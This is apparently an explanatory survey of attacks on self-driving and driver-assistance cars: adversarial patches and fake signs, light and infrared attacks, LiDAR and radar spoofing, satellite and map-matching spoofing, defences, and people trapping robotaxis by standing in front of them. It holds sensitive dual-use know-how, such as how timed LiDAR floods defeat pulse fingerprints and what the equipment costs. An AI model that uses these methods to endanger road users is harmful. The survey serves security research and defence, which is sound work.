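Wang and colleagues carried out the broadest test of production cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five models, all from 2023 or 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They used printed patches to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign to test.

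The patches came from three published methods, by Eykholt's team (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019), and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with the inventors' advice. In the original test conditions, two of the rebuilt attacks had success rates within three percentage points of the published ones, and the third did better than its published rate. The team prepared each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The five pairs, three methods and two surrogates gave 30 combinations.

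The tests took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park. The researchers started each run about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph, the fastest the site allowed. They made three runs for each combination. An attack succeeded only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign.

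Every car recognised every sign without patches. The patches failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were on stop signs, against the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The original papers had reported success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%, on networks the attackers had not used to design the patches. The method by Jia and colleagues, which had the highest published rate, failed against every car, although they had reported that it fooled an unnamed production model.

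### A sign remembered for a minute

Wang and colleagues then found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory after they disappear from view. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there, and the fourth never did. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds after it disappears from view. The three cars seem to store the sign with its position and clear it only after driving past.

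Because of this spatial memory, an attacker has to fool the car over stretches of road rather than in single frames. Suppose a car can detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise what it sees. It covers v × t in that time, so the approach contains m = d ÷ (v × t) stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign. The arithmetic is otherwise the same as for single frames. A hiding attack has to succeed in all m stretches, because a clear view in any one of them puts the sign into memory, while an appearing attack has to succeed in only one.

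Researchers usually measure an attack's success rate per frame over a few ranges of distance, such as 0 to 5 metres and 5 to 10 metres. If there are n ranges with rates f₁ to fₙ, Wang and colleagues estimate success for the whole system as:

hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

The exponent m/n adjusts for the number of stretches in each range. When the rates are equal, a hiding attack is never easier than an appearing attack and can be much harder. For example, if both work in half the frames at every distance, over five stretches the hiding attack has a 3.1% chance of succeeding and the appearing attack has a 96.9% chance.

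To see how much this matters for published attacks, Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding patches and measured them outdoors on stop signs at up to 30 metres. They then applied the formula to speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second. The table gives average rates per frame and estimates for the whole system, first on the network used to design each patch and then on six others.

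| Hiding attack | Per frame, known network | Whole system, known network | Per frame, six other networks | Whole system, six other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's team, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak at a single range of distances. On the network used to design it, the 2018 patch hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with spatial memory would probably detect and store the sign. Spatial memory helps appearing attacks, because the car can store a fake sign too. By the new measure, Zhao and colleagues' fake stop sign succeeds 87.6% of the time on the known network and 64.2% on the others. When success was counted per frame on the known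 network, their hiding attack had looked about three times as effective as their appearing attack.

### What the memory does not explain

The results for individual cars do not support the conclusion that spatial memory caused the failures in all 28 failed combinations. The car without spatial memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the patches did not transfer to the cars' networks. The researchers could not say why one car's stop sign detection was so vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer networks.

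Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that works half the time would have a one in eight chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues argue that 30 runs for each combination would have taken at least ten hours, and that the change in daylight over that time would have made the results hard to compare.

The low speed probably made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic. Suppose an attack works in 90% of frames at every distance up to 30 metres, and the car needs half a second to memorise a sign. At 25 mph the approach contains about 5.4 half-second stretches, and the formula gives a 57% chance of hiding the sign. At 5 mph there are about 27 stretches, and the chance falls to 6%. The real difference is likely to be smaller, because a slow car's view changes little from one stretch to the next.

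Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all five possible brands, although they tested only four, and assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one they tested. They also left appearing attacks out of the physical test, although these are the greater danger according to their own formula.

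### Signs that are not there

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested appearing attacks on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. They used a diffusion model to generate pictures that look like logos or street art but that a network classifies as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

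The researchers drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or to one side. They moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. The dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs. This rate is for the whole recognition system, and the researchers had no access to the cars' software. The result fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, although newer methods and different cars may also explain part of the difference.

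The pictures were somewhat conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign and only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

A car that displays a false sign on its screen also doesn't necessarily make an emergency stop. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where a fake stop sign halted the car in all ten runs. Three older fakes, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, never stopped it. The simulated car recognised Zhao's sign only at short range, too late to affect its decision. An appearing attack may therefore need to work on just one stretch of road to put a sign on the dashboard, but to stop the car it has to work early enough to affect the car's decision.

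Phantoms are pictures that a projector or an electronic display shows briefly. Ben Nassi and colleagues studied "split-second" phantoms in 2020. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes displays that show false pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, which can make a car brake hard or go too fast. A phantom leaves nothing behind for investigators to find. Spatial memory could make a phantom sign more effective, since three of the cars on the roof kept a sign in memory for a minute after it was in view for one second. However, that test used real signs and did not cover phantom pedestrians.

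### Lanes, obstacles and steering

A false lane line can affect a car's steering directly, whereas a false sign must first affect a decision about speed. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab examined a Tesla and, according to Morgulis and colleagues, found that the car might miss a heavily blurred lane line or detect a false lane from certain stickers on the road. At that time the lab had not shown the false lane in real driving. The lab also set off the automatic wipers by showing visual noise on a screen in front of the car.

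In 2021, Sato and colleagues published the "dirty road" attack on lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers to keep the car in its lane. The attacker lays a patch on the road that looks like ordinary dirt or wear, and the car steers off to one side. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that the car leaves its lane within a driver's reaction time, so a driver supervising the system may notice the mistake too late to correct it.

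Lane detectors also make such mistakes without an attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tests them on cracks, road repairs, tyre marks and guard rails, which can all look like lane lines, and on the striped shadows of railings. Because these mistakes can have ordinary causes, a deliberate attack would be hard to prove after a crash.

Other attacks mislead a car about where objects are. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from the YOLOv3 detector, and a camouflage pattern that misled vehicle detectors in a driving simulator. They also describe posters that blend into the road surface and make camera-based detectors report obstacles that do not exist. The posters' inventors tested them physically. A missed detection does not always lead to a crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks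 on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which attacks made more than 70% of detections fail but had no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

That protection may be weaker in newer designs, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on such planners using recorded driving data rather than a moving car. For two of the planners, the share of cases on one recorded drive that ended in a collision rose from 16.7% without a patch to 33.3% with one. None of the planned paths left the road or entered the wrong lane, so the patches mainly caused frontal collisions. The high collision rate without a patch suggests that this drive was already difficult for the planners.

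*Beyond Crash* (2026) goes further and describes an attack that steered a physical test vehicle. The researchers programmed the vehicle to go straight, then showed it a series of different patches on a phone screen. It turned left, went straight or turned right according to the patch, completing the whole sequence in both test environments. An attacker who can choose a car's direction could do more than cause a crash, but the researchers tested a research platform, not a car on sale.

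### Attacks with light

Attackers can change what a camera records by using light instead of a printed pattern. Gupta and Passerone describe how researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a network then read as 80 km/h. Another team misled sign classifiers with shadows.

Attackers can use flickering light-emitting diodes (LEDs) to mislead cameras that read a picture one row at a time, as many do. If an LED lighting a road sign flickers too fast for people to notice, the camera records some rows as bright and others as dark, so the sign appears striped in the picture. Retroreflective patches send light back towards its source, so they look harmless by day but shine at night in the headlights of an approaching car.

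Some cameras also register infrared light. In 2024 Sato and colleagues described an attack that reflects an infrared laser off a traffic sign, which is a much easier target than the lens of a moving car because it stands still. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) presents a cheap infrared attack that can also aim for a particular wrong answer. The attack was tested only on open models, not on any manufacturer's system. A filter that blocks infrared would remove the signal, but it would also worsen night vision in cars that rely on infrared.

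The table compares what each method requires. A laser can work from further away than a lamp because its beam stays narrow, while a lamp's light spreads out and weakens with distance.

| Method | Position and aim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Clear lines to the sun and the sign, with new aim as the sun moves | Direct sunlight |
| Shadow | An object between the sun and the sign | Direct sunlight, for a limited time each day |
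| Flickering LEDs | Lamps near enough to light the sign, with timing that suits the camera | Surroundings dim enough for the lamps to show |
| Infrared laser | A clear line to the sign and steady aim | A camera that registers infrared |
| Retroreflective patch | One visit to the sign and no aiming afterwards | Night, with headlights on |

A light can also interfere with the map of nearby lane lines and road edges that some cars draw as they move. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of this with a flashlight and a real test vehicle on closed roads in an industrial park, with a team member holding a remote emergency brake. Flashing lights can cause problems even when nobody intends harm, and *PaniCar* (2025) proposes a way to protect driver-assistance cameras from the lights of emergency vehicles.

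### What the manufacturers know

Researchers have generally warned companies before publishing. The near-infrared team told Mercedes, Tesla, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, and the camera and sensor makers Sony and OnSemi about their attack, and sent them a proposed detection method. The map researchers contacted the affected companies and the models' maintainers. Ma and colleagues removed from their pictures anything that would identify the two brands they had fooled.

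Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results. The only response they describe is an agreement about anonymity. Because of that agreement, their list of five possible models includes one they did not test. Owners of these models therefore cannot tell whether theirs is the one that missed the stop signs, or whether its maker has since fixed the fault.

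## Attacking LiDAR, radar and combined sensors

Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR and radar as well as cameras. LiDAR and radar each send out a signal and measure its reflection, so an attacker who sends a convincing fake reflection can make the sensor detect obstacles that do not exist or miss real ones.

### Timing a false echo

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared light in a known direction and waits for an echo. If c is the speed of light and t is the delay, the distance to the object is:

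d = c × t ÷ 2

The sensor halves the distance because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds has travelled 30 metres, and the sensor records a point 15 metres away. A false pulse that enters the sensor at that moment gives the same reading even if the road is empty. The LiDAR repeats the measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, and a detector searches the cloud for groups of points shaped like cars or people.

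The simplest attack picks up the LiDAR's pulse and sends back a copy. It cannot make an object appear nearer than the attacker, because the pulse has to reach the attacker first. For an attacker 20 metres away to make an object appear at 10 metres, the false pulse must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The false pulse takes that long to travel the 20 metres, so the attacker has to fire at the same instant as the LiDAR. This requires knowing the LiDAR's scanning pattern and where it is in that pattern.

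With that knowledge, an attacker can also hide an object by making its points appear far away, or so close that the sensor discards them. A cruder method, which needs no synchronisation, is to flood the receiver with rapid pulses. LiDAR software generally keeps the strongest peak in each measurement, and light directly from a laser is usually stronger than light scattered off a pedestrian's coat. The pedestrian's echo still reaches the sensor, but the software records a false one at a random distance instead.

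### From a few points to a flood

In 2019 Cao and colleagues attacked the LiDAR perception in Apollo, open driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Imitating a complete car would have taken many false points across a wide view. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* that attackers instead search for a small arrangement of points that the neural network mistakes for an object. In 2020 Sun and colleagues used up to 200 false points in physical tests on a stationary sensor from no more than 5 metres away.

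Newer LiDARs make such precise placement much harder by randomly varying the time between pulses. Some also use a pulse fingerprint, firing pulses in pairs with a changing gap and accepting only echoes with the right gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, so the protection against attackers is a side benefit.

Random timing does not stop a flood, which never depended on timing. Sato and colleagues tested newer LiDARs in 2024 and found that a flood removed objects from most of them, but it had little effect on those with fingerprints. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), explain why a faster flood can still get through. If the sensor accepts a gap that is wrong by up to T, and the attacker's pulses are A apart, the ideal chance of a match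 is:

p = T ÷ A, up to a maximum of 1

With a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds, pulses fired 1,000 nanoseconds apart match by chance 5% of the time, while pulses 50 nanoseconds apart always match. But firing that fast overheats the laser and weakens its pulses until the real echo is stronger. The researchers therefore fired only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, and let the laser cool for the rest of each rotation. In indoor tests on two commercial LiDARs with fingerprints, this timed flood removed 96% and 100% of the points in the target area, compared with about 20% at most for a continuous flood.

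### What moving vehicles did

Before 2025, physical tests used stationary sensors or vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, with attacks from at most 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues built a device that automatically tracks a LiDAR and put it beside a private test road. Its parts cost about $2,300, not counting about $11,000 of laboratory equipment and a laptop. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the device and 2 metres from the lane as a car approached. The attack started when the car was about 110 metres away. Distances in the table are between the car and the pedestrian or phantom.

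| Vehicle and speed | LiDAR | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by a person at 60 km/h | Livox Horizon | Flood to hide a pedestrian | Hidden in every scan from 70 to 30 metres, in 96% from 30 to 20 metres and in 85% closer in |
| Driven by a person at 60 km/h | Hesai AT128, with a fingerprint | Timed flood to hide a pedestrian | Hidden in every scan from 70 to 40 metres, in 87% from 40 to 30 metres and in 50% from 30 to 20 metres |
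| Driven by a person at 60 km/h | Velodyne VLP-32c, an older design | Phantom wall | About 1,000 false points on average at 20 to 30 metres |
| Driving itself at up to 5 km/h | Velodyne VLP-32c | Flood to hide an inflatable car | Drove into the inflatable car |
| Driving itself at up to 15 km/h | Velodyne VLP-32c | Phantom wall | Stopped, and stayed there while the attack lasted |

In the fast tests, at 60 km/h, a person was driving, so the results show what a detector found in the LiDAR data but not whether a self-driving car would have braked. In the slow tests, a small development platform drove itself using the open-source software Autoware.ai. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of the inflatable car. It detected obstacles from LiDAR alone, so it could not check the false reading against camera or radar data.

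The result for the Livox sensor is the more worrying of the two at high speed. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. If the attack hides a pedestrian in the car's lane until the car is 20 metres away, and the software takes half a second to respond, the car travels 8 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. But the rates come from only four passes at each speed. At ten scans a second, four passes at 60 km/h would give about 24 scans for each 10 metres of road.

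The figures for the Hesai sensor are harder to interpret because, even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only about half of the scans between 10 and 40 metres. A 50% attack success rate at that range may therefore reflect a poor detector. Beyond 50 metres, the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and never during it, which is much clearer evidence that the attack works. Sato and colleagues say the attack failed in some scans because their equipment did not detect the LiDAR's light and so did not fire.

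Before publishing, the researchers warned companies that use LiDAR in their automated cars. They acknowledge that driverless taxis such as Waymo's may have their own defences, which these tests did not cover.

### Mirrors, interference and radar

An attacker can mislead LiDAR without a laser. LiDAR software calculates an object's position as if light travelled in a straight line to the object and back. If a pulse hits a mirror 10 metres away and bounces to a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the sensor records a point 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror. A surface that deflects the light elsewhere may return no echo. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects hid an obstacle from some LiDARs at distances down to 5 metres, but less reliably at shorter distances. They also describe work by Jin and colleagues, who used electromagnetic interference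 to alter a LiDAR's point cloud and switch the sensor off.

Car radar usually measures distance through frequency instead of timing a pulse. It transmits a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, and compares each echo with the signal that it is sending at that moment. The difference in frequency is:

f = k × 2d ÷ c

Here k is the rate at which the frequency rises. If it rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from an object 15 metres away returns 100 nanoseconds after the signal was sent, and its frequency differs by 3 megahertz from what the radar is then transmitting. An attacker who transmits a copy of the signal with a different offset can therefore make an object appear at another distance. The attacker does not need to know the radar's settings in advance, because equipment can estimate them from the signals it receives and predict the next signals.

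Radar signals weaken with distance, so the attacker has to be fairly close. Hiding an object generally takes a signal strong enough to saturate the receiver. Passive attacks use a tag or patch of specially designed material to change the echo without transmitting anything. Attacks on radar can be dangerous even in an ordinary car, because radar often controls automatic emergency braking.

### Combining sensors

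In early fusion, the software merges data from several sensors before it looks for objects. For example, it can project LiDAR points onto the camera picture and give a neural network both. This lets the network learn how the two relate, but it requires precise alignment and more computing. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches their results. Khan and colleagues describe a common method that projects the LiDAR's box for an object onto the picture and accepts a match if that box overlaps the camera's box enough.

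Which attacks are easier depends on how the software handles disagreements between sensors. Suppose an attack on the camera works 60% of the time, an attack on the LiDAR works 90% of the time, and the two are independent. If the software reports anything that either sensor detects, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide an object, which works 54% of the time, but only one to create a phantom object, which works 96% of the time. If the software requires both sensors to agree, hiding an object works 96% of the time and creating a phantom works 54% of the time. Requiring agreement therefore reduces needless stops but makes it easier to hide a pedestrian, unless the software can also judge which sensor is wrong.

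A second LiDAR adds less protection than a different kind of sensor. Sato and colleagues note that LiDARs on the same car interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so probably only one covers each area. An attacker could also aim a separate device at each LiDAR.

Cao and colleagues designed an attack on camera and LiDAR together in 2021. They altered the shape of a physical object so that neither sensor's detector would recognise it as an obstacle. An object's shape affects both how it looks to a camera and where laser pulses hit it. The attacker does not have to aim anything at the car or synchronise two devices, but the object has to keep working as the car approaches and its view changes.

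The "frustum" attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022, changes only the LiDAR data. A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance, so a box around a car in a picture corresponds to a region, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. If the camera detects a real car 40 metres ahead, false LiDAR points 20 metres ahead in the same direction fall inside the same box. Both sensors then detect a car, but the LiDAR gives the wrong distance. The study's physical tests used a stationary LiDAR no more than 5 metres away.

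Khan and colleagues cite a study in which specially designed objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Their own attack combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points to create a phantom object that both sensors detect, but they tested it only in simulation.

Researchers have tested few attacks on sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. Their main table lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been tested on a system that combined sensors. The other 55 may work on such a system, but their published success rates do not show whether they do.

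### Following an error to the wheels

A false LiDAR reading has to get through detection, fusion, tracking and planning before it affects the brakes. For each attack, Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew a graph of the errors it causes and the conditions under which one error leads to the next. Three conditions recur: how precise the error is, how long it lasts and how close it is to the car.

Precision is the attacker's control over the error. Weather, sensor noise and not knowing the car's software all reduce it. One attack in the survey uses false satellite signals to distort a car's point cloud, but the attacker has to calculate those signals from the car's own LiDAR data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Flooding a sensor takes little precision because any random reading will do, whereas a phantom car needs a plausible shape and position.

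An attack's duration matters because tracking fills in short gaps in detection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as high only if it succeeds in at least 90% of frames. The flood against the Livox sensor met that threshold until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. The timed flood against the Hesai sensor fell just short of it between 40 and 30 metres. Tracking can also prolong an error by filling gaps in a phantom object's path.

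An error generally has to be close to the car's path to cause an emergency stop or a collision. This is harder for the attacker, because nearby objects return more points and a convincing imitation needs more of them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider phantoms within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors. (A phantom further away can still cause braking if the car predicts that it will cross its path, which is a weakness in planning.)

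The phantom wall that stopped the self-driving platform met all three conditions. It stayed directly in the vehicle's path throughout the attack, and the older LiDAR's regular pattern let the attackers place it precisely. Complete driving systems can be less predictable. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's recorded path before predicting its next move, and makes no prediction if the object is barely moving. An attack that depends on a false prediction for a parked car would fail against Apollo, even if it worked against a simpler chain of programs in a laboratory.

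Fusion can also pass an error on to later stages of the software. BEVFusion, a neural network that combines LiDAR with cameras, missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead when Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in recorded drives by one second. In another test, they switched a nearby object's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car's history, so the software briefly had no basis for predicting where the car would go. Both tests changed data in software rather than through a physical attack, so they show how an error spreads but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

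### Misleading a car about its own position

A self-driving car can leave the road if it misjudges its own position, even when it detects its surroundings correctly. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that a position error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, may be enough to take a car out of its lane.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. In satellite-signal spoofing, an attacker transmits forged signals that are slightly stronger than the real ones. A sudden jump in the calculated position would look suspicious, so the attacker usually starts by matching the true position and then gradually shifts the calculated one away from it.

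Self-driving cars combine the satellite position with LiDAR and motion sensors, which limits the damage. In a simplified version, the software takes a weighted average:

position = w × satellite position + (1 − w) × position from the other sensors

If w is 0.1, a false offset of 2 metres moves the estimate by 0.2 metres, which, by the figures above, is not enough to take the car out of its lane. If w rises to 0.5 because the other sensors have become less certain, the same offset moves the estimate by a full metre. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Shen and colleagues spoofed the satellite signal at such moments, when it could override more reliable sensors. The attacker has to maintain the false signal throughout, and it is often accurate to no better than about a metre.

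Attackers can also mislead LiDAR map matching, which estimates the car's movement by finding the best fit between each new scan and earlier scans or a stored map. City streets and building interiors are usually hard to attack because their many walls and corners leave only one good fit. Nagata and colleagues injected a false wall or corner that moved towards and away from the car. The software ignores any point that appears to move too far between scans. If that limit is 1 metre and the LiDAR makes ten scans a second, a false wall can move at nearly 10 metres a second without being ignored. The software then attributes part of the wall's movement to the car.

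In simulation, this attack produced a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, averaged over three open-source programs. A stationary false wall did so in 22.8%. The researchers also attacked a real Velodyne VLP-16 LiDAR on a small indoor rig and reported success rates near 100%. These rates come from running the programs 100 times on each recorded dataset with different random starting conditions, so they show how consistently the programs failed on the same corrupted data, not how often separate attacks would succeed. The method also requires a predictable scanning pattern, which newer LiDARs with random timing do not have.

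### Defences inside the sensor

Random timing is the best available protection against precisely placed phantoms, but stopping a flood requires a way to recognise the real echo. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, add the strength of the pulses to the fingerprint. Their LiDAR chip is designed to fire each pair with a random gap, g, and a random ratio of strengths, r. It accepts an echo only if both are close to the values it sent:

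|measured gap − g| ≤ T and |measured ratio − r| ≤ E

T and E are the permitted errors. Distance and dark clothing weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio of their strengths stays almost the same in a real echo. A rapid flood of fake pulses will contain pairs with the right gap, but most of those pairs will have the wrong ratio.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the prototype kept 73% of its points during a flood, compared with none without the fingerprint. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, as the sensor did not yet do this in real time. They tested one kind of flood, and note that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require another defence, because a faithful copy has the right gap and ratio.

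*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the real echo after an attack. A LiDAR normally records how the returning light varies over time, keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest, which often still contains the real echo. Many modern LiDARs also measure in several directions at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern of pulses in all of these measurements, while real echoes differ because each of the LiDAR's own beams hits something different. Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network to find the shared pattern and remove it.

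They trained the network entirely on simulated attacks, then tested it on a real LiDAR under a real flood, across seven scenes and 700 frames. It recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. On simulated data, the network recovered at least 82% of individual points if the LiDAR measured in several directions at once. Subtracting the average signal, a much simpler method, recovered at most 46%. A car would need enough computing power to process the LiDAR's full signal, which most LiDARs do not make available. The network processed about 32 scans a second on a powerful graphics card.

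Kentaro Yoshioka's laboratory at Keio University took part in both of these defence studies and in the studies of attacks on moving vehicles and on map matching. Its researchers know the attacks well, but tests by an independent team would be stronger evidence that the defences work.

For map matching, Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that needs no new hardware. It compares the speed and direction calculated from LiDAR with those from the car's motion sensors. If they differ too much, the car ignores the LiDAR position and relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends. The defence was tested only in simulation, where 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors that attacks caused. Because small errors in the motion sensors accumulate, the car can rely on them during a short attack but not a long one. The researchers also found it difficult to choose the best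 settings for an unfamiliar route.

Detecting an attack is easier than repairing the data, because a flood leaves an unusually random pattern of points. Sato and colleagues recommend that a car that detects an attack should at least slow down, as a human driver would in fog. Slowing down would reduce the force of a collision, but it would also let anyone with a suitable laser slow traffic deliberately.

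## Exploiting how a driverless car decides

A driverless car can detect everything around it correctly and still do what an attacker wants. Its makers program it not to drive at people, so anyone can stop it by standing in front of it. This takes no laser, printed pattern or knowledge of neural networks. Better sensors do not prevent this, because the attack relies on the car detecting the person.

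### Stopping for whoever stands in the way

A planner typically generates many possible paths, discards any that would bring the car too close to a person or object, and chooses the best of the rest. If the car has to stay a metre away from people, someone standing half a metre from the front bumper rules out every path forwards. A second person behind the car rules out reversing, so the car stays still. A human driver might edge forward and expect the person to move, but a car that never does this will wait for as long as the attackers stay there. Waymo's rules are probably more complicated, but people have repeatedly blocked its cars this way.

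In 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel protested against driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024). The taxis belonged to Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. A cone on the bonnet can keep a car from moving until someone removes it. In 2024 a man immobilised a driverless taxi with passengers inside by covering its sensors. That car had lost its view of the road, so stopping was the cautious response, as it was with the cones.

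Some people who block cars target the passengers. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes men who blocked a taxi to get the phone number of the woman inside, and a gang who spray-painted the windows of another while passengers were inside. Waymo told the news site that such events were "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of trips a month. People also attack empty cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say* (2025) reports that a crowd surrounded one at a red light in January 2025, and that video showed it with a door torn off and its windows shattered.

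In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a stationary Waymo for about six minutes and screamed at its three passengers for "giving money to a robot". He also tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the passengers, according to a summary of the New York Times' account by SFist, a local news site. The passengers called Waymo's support staff, who told them to stay inside. The company would not order the car to move with someone so close, and its software prevented passengers from driving. The car drove off once the man was far enough away, and the police arrived later. One of the passengers, Doug Fulop, has since stopped using Waymo at night.

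Waymo deliberately limits what its remote staff can do. They can suggest a path or a lane, but the car's software does the driving. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that they "provide guidance" but "do not drive the vehicles", according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Some of these staff work in the Philippines, and a separate team in the United States works with the emergency services after a collision. Limiting remote control would make it harder for someone who broke into the remote assistance system to steer a car into a crowd, but it also means that remote staff can't drive a trapped passenger to safety.

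The man who egged Waymo's cars in Denver in autumn 2026 exploited the same caution about 30 times. He would stop in front of a taxi and surround it with cones from the boot of his car so that it could not move. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he sometimes left the taxi blocked in. One passenger said he had felt safe inside and doubted that the man had noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Waymo called the vandalism unacceptable and reported seven of the incidents to the police. Prosecutors did not believe a crime had taken place, because there was no damage, but were still collecting evidence.

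Waymo put its costs at about $2,000, or less than $70 per incident. It also had to take the cars off the road for cleaning. The company has sued people in the San Francisco area whom it accuses of slashing tyres and ramming a car, but when someone only blocks a taxi, Waymo has no repair costs to sue for.

### What the caution is worth

The same caution that traps passengers also protects pedestrians. Waymo's data, cited in peer-reviewed studies, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. For all crashes with injuries, the company's figure is 82% fewer. Peer review checks the method, but a study that relies on the company's data is not fully independent. Neither figure shows how much of the benefit comes from stopping for people, since the cars are also never drunk or tired. Their caution also has gaps. The American government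 opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses.

A car could in principle recognise an attacker and move slowly forward until he stepped aside, but nearly everyone who stands in front of a car is harmless. Suppose one in 100,000 of these people is an attacker, and the software recognises every attacker but mistakes one harmless person in 1,000 for an attacker. For each attacker it pushed past, the car would also drive at about 100 harmless people. A remote worker might make fewer mistakes, but would have to judge the scene through the car's cameras, and an attacker could try to deceive the worker.

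Some passengers may prefer a car that waits. Anders Sorman-Nilsson was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on electric bikes surrounded it and tried to open the doors. He told the New York Times that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet or phone. The car's cameras also recorded the group. Locked doors and cameras help less against someone who wants to hurt the passengers and does not care about being filmed.

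### One cause, many cars

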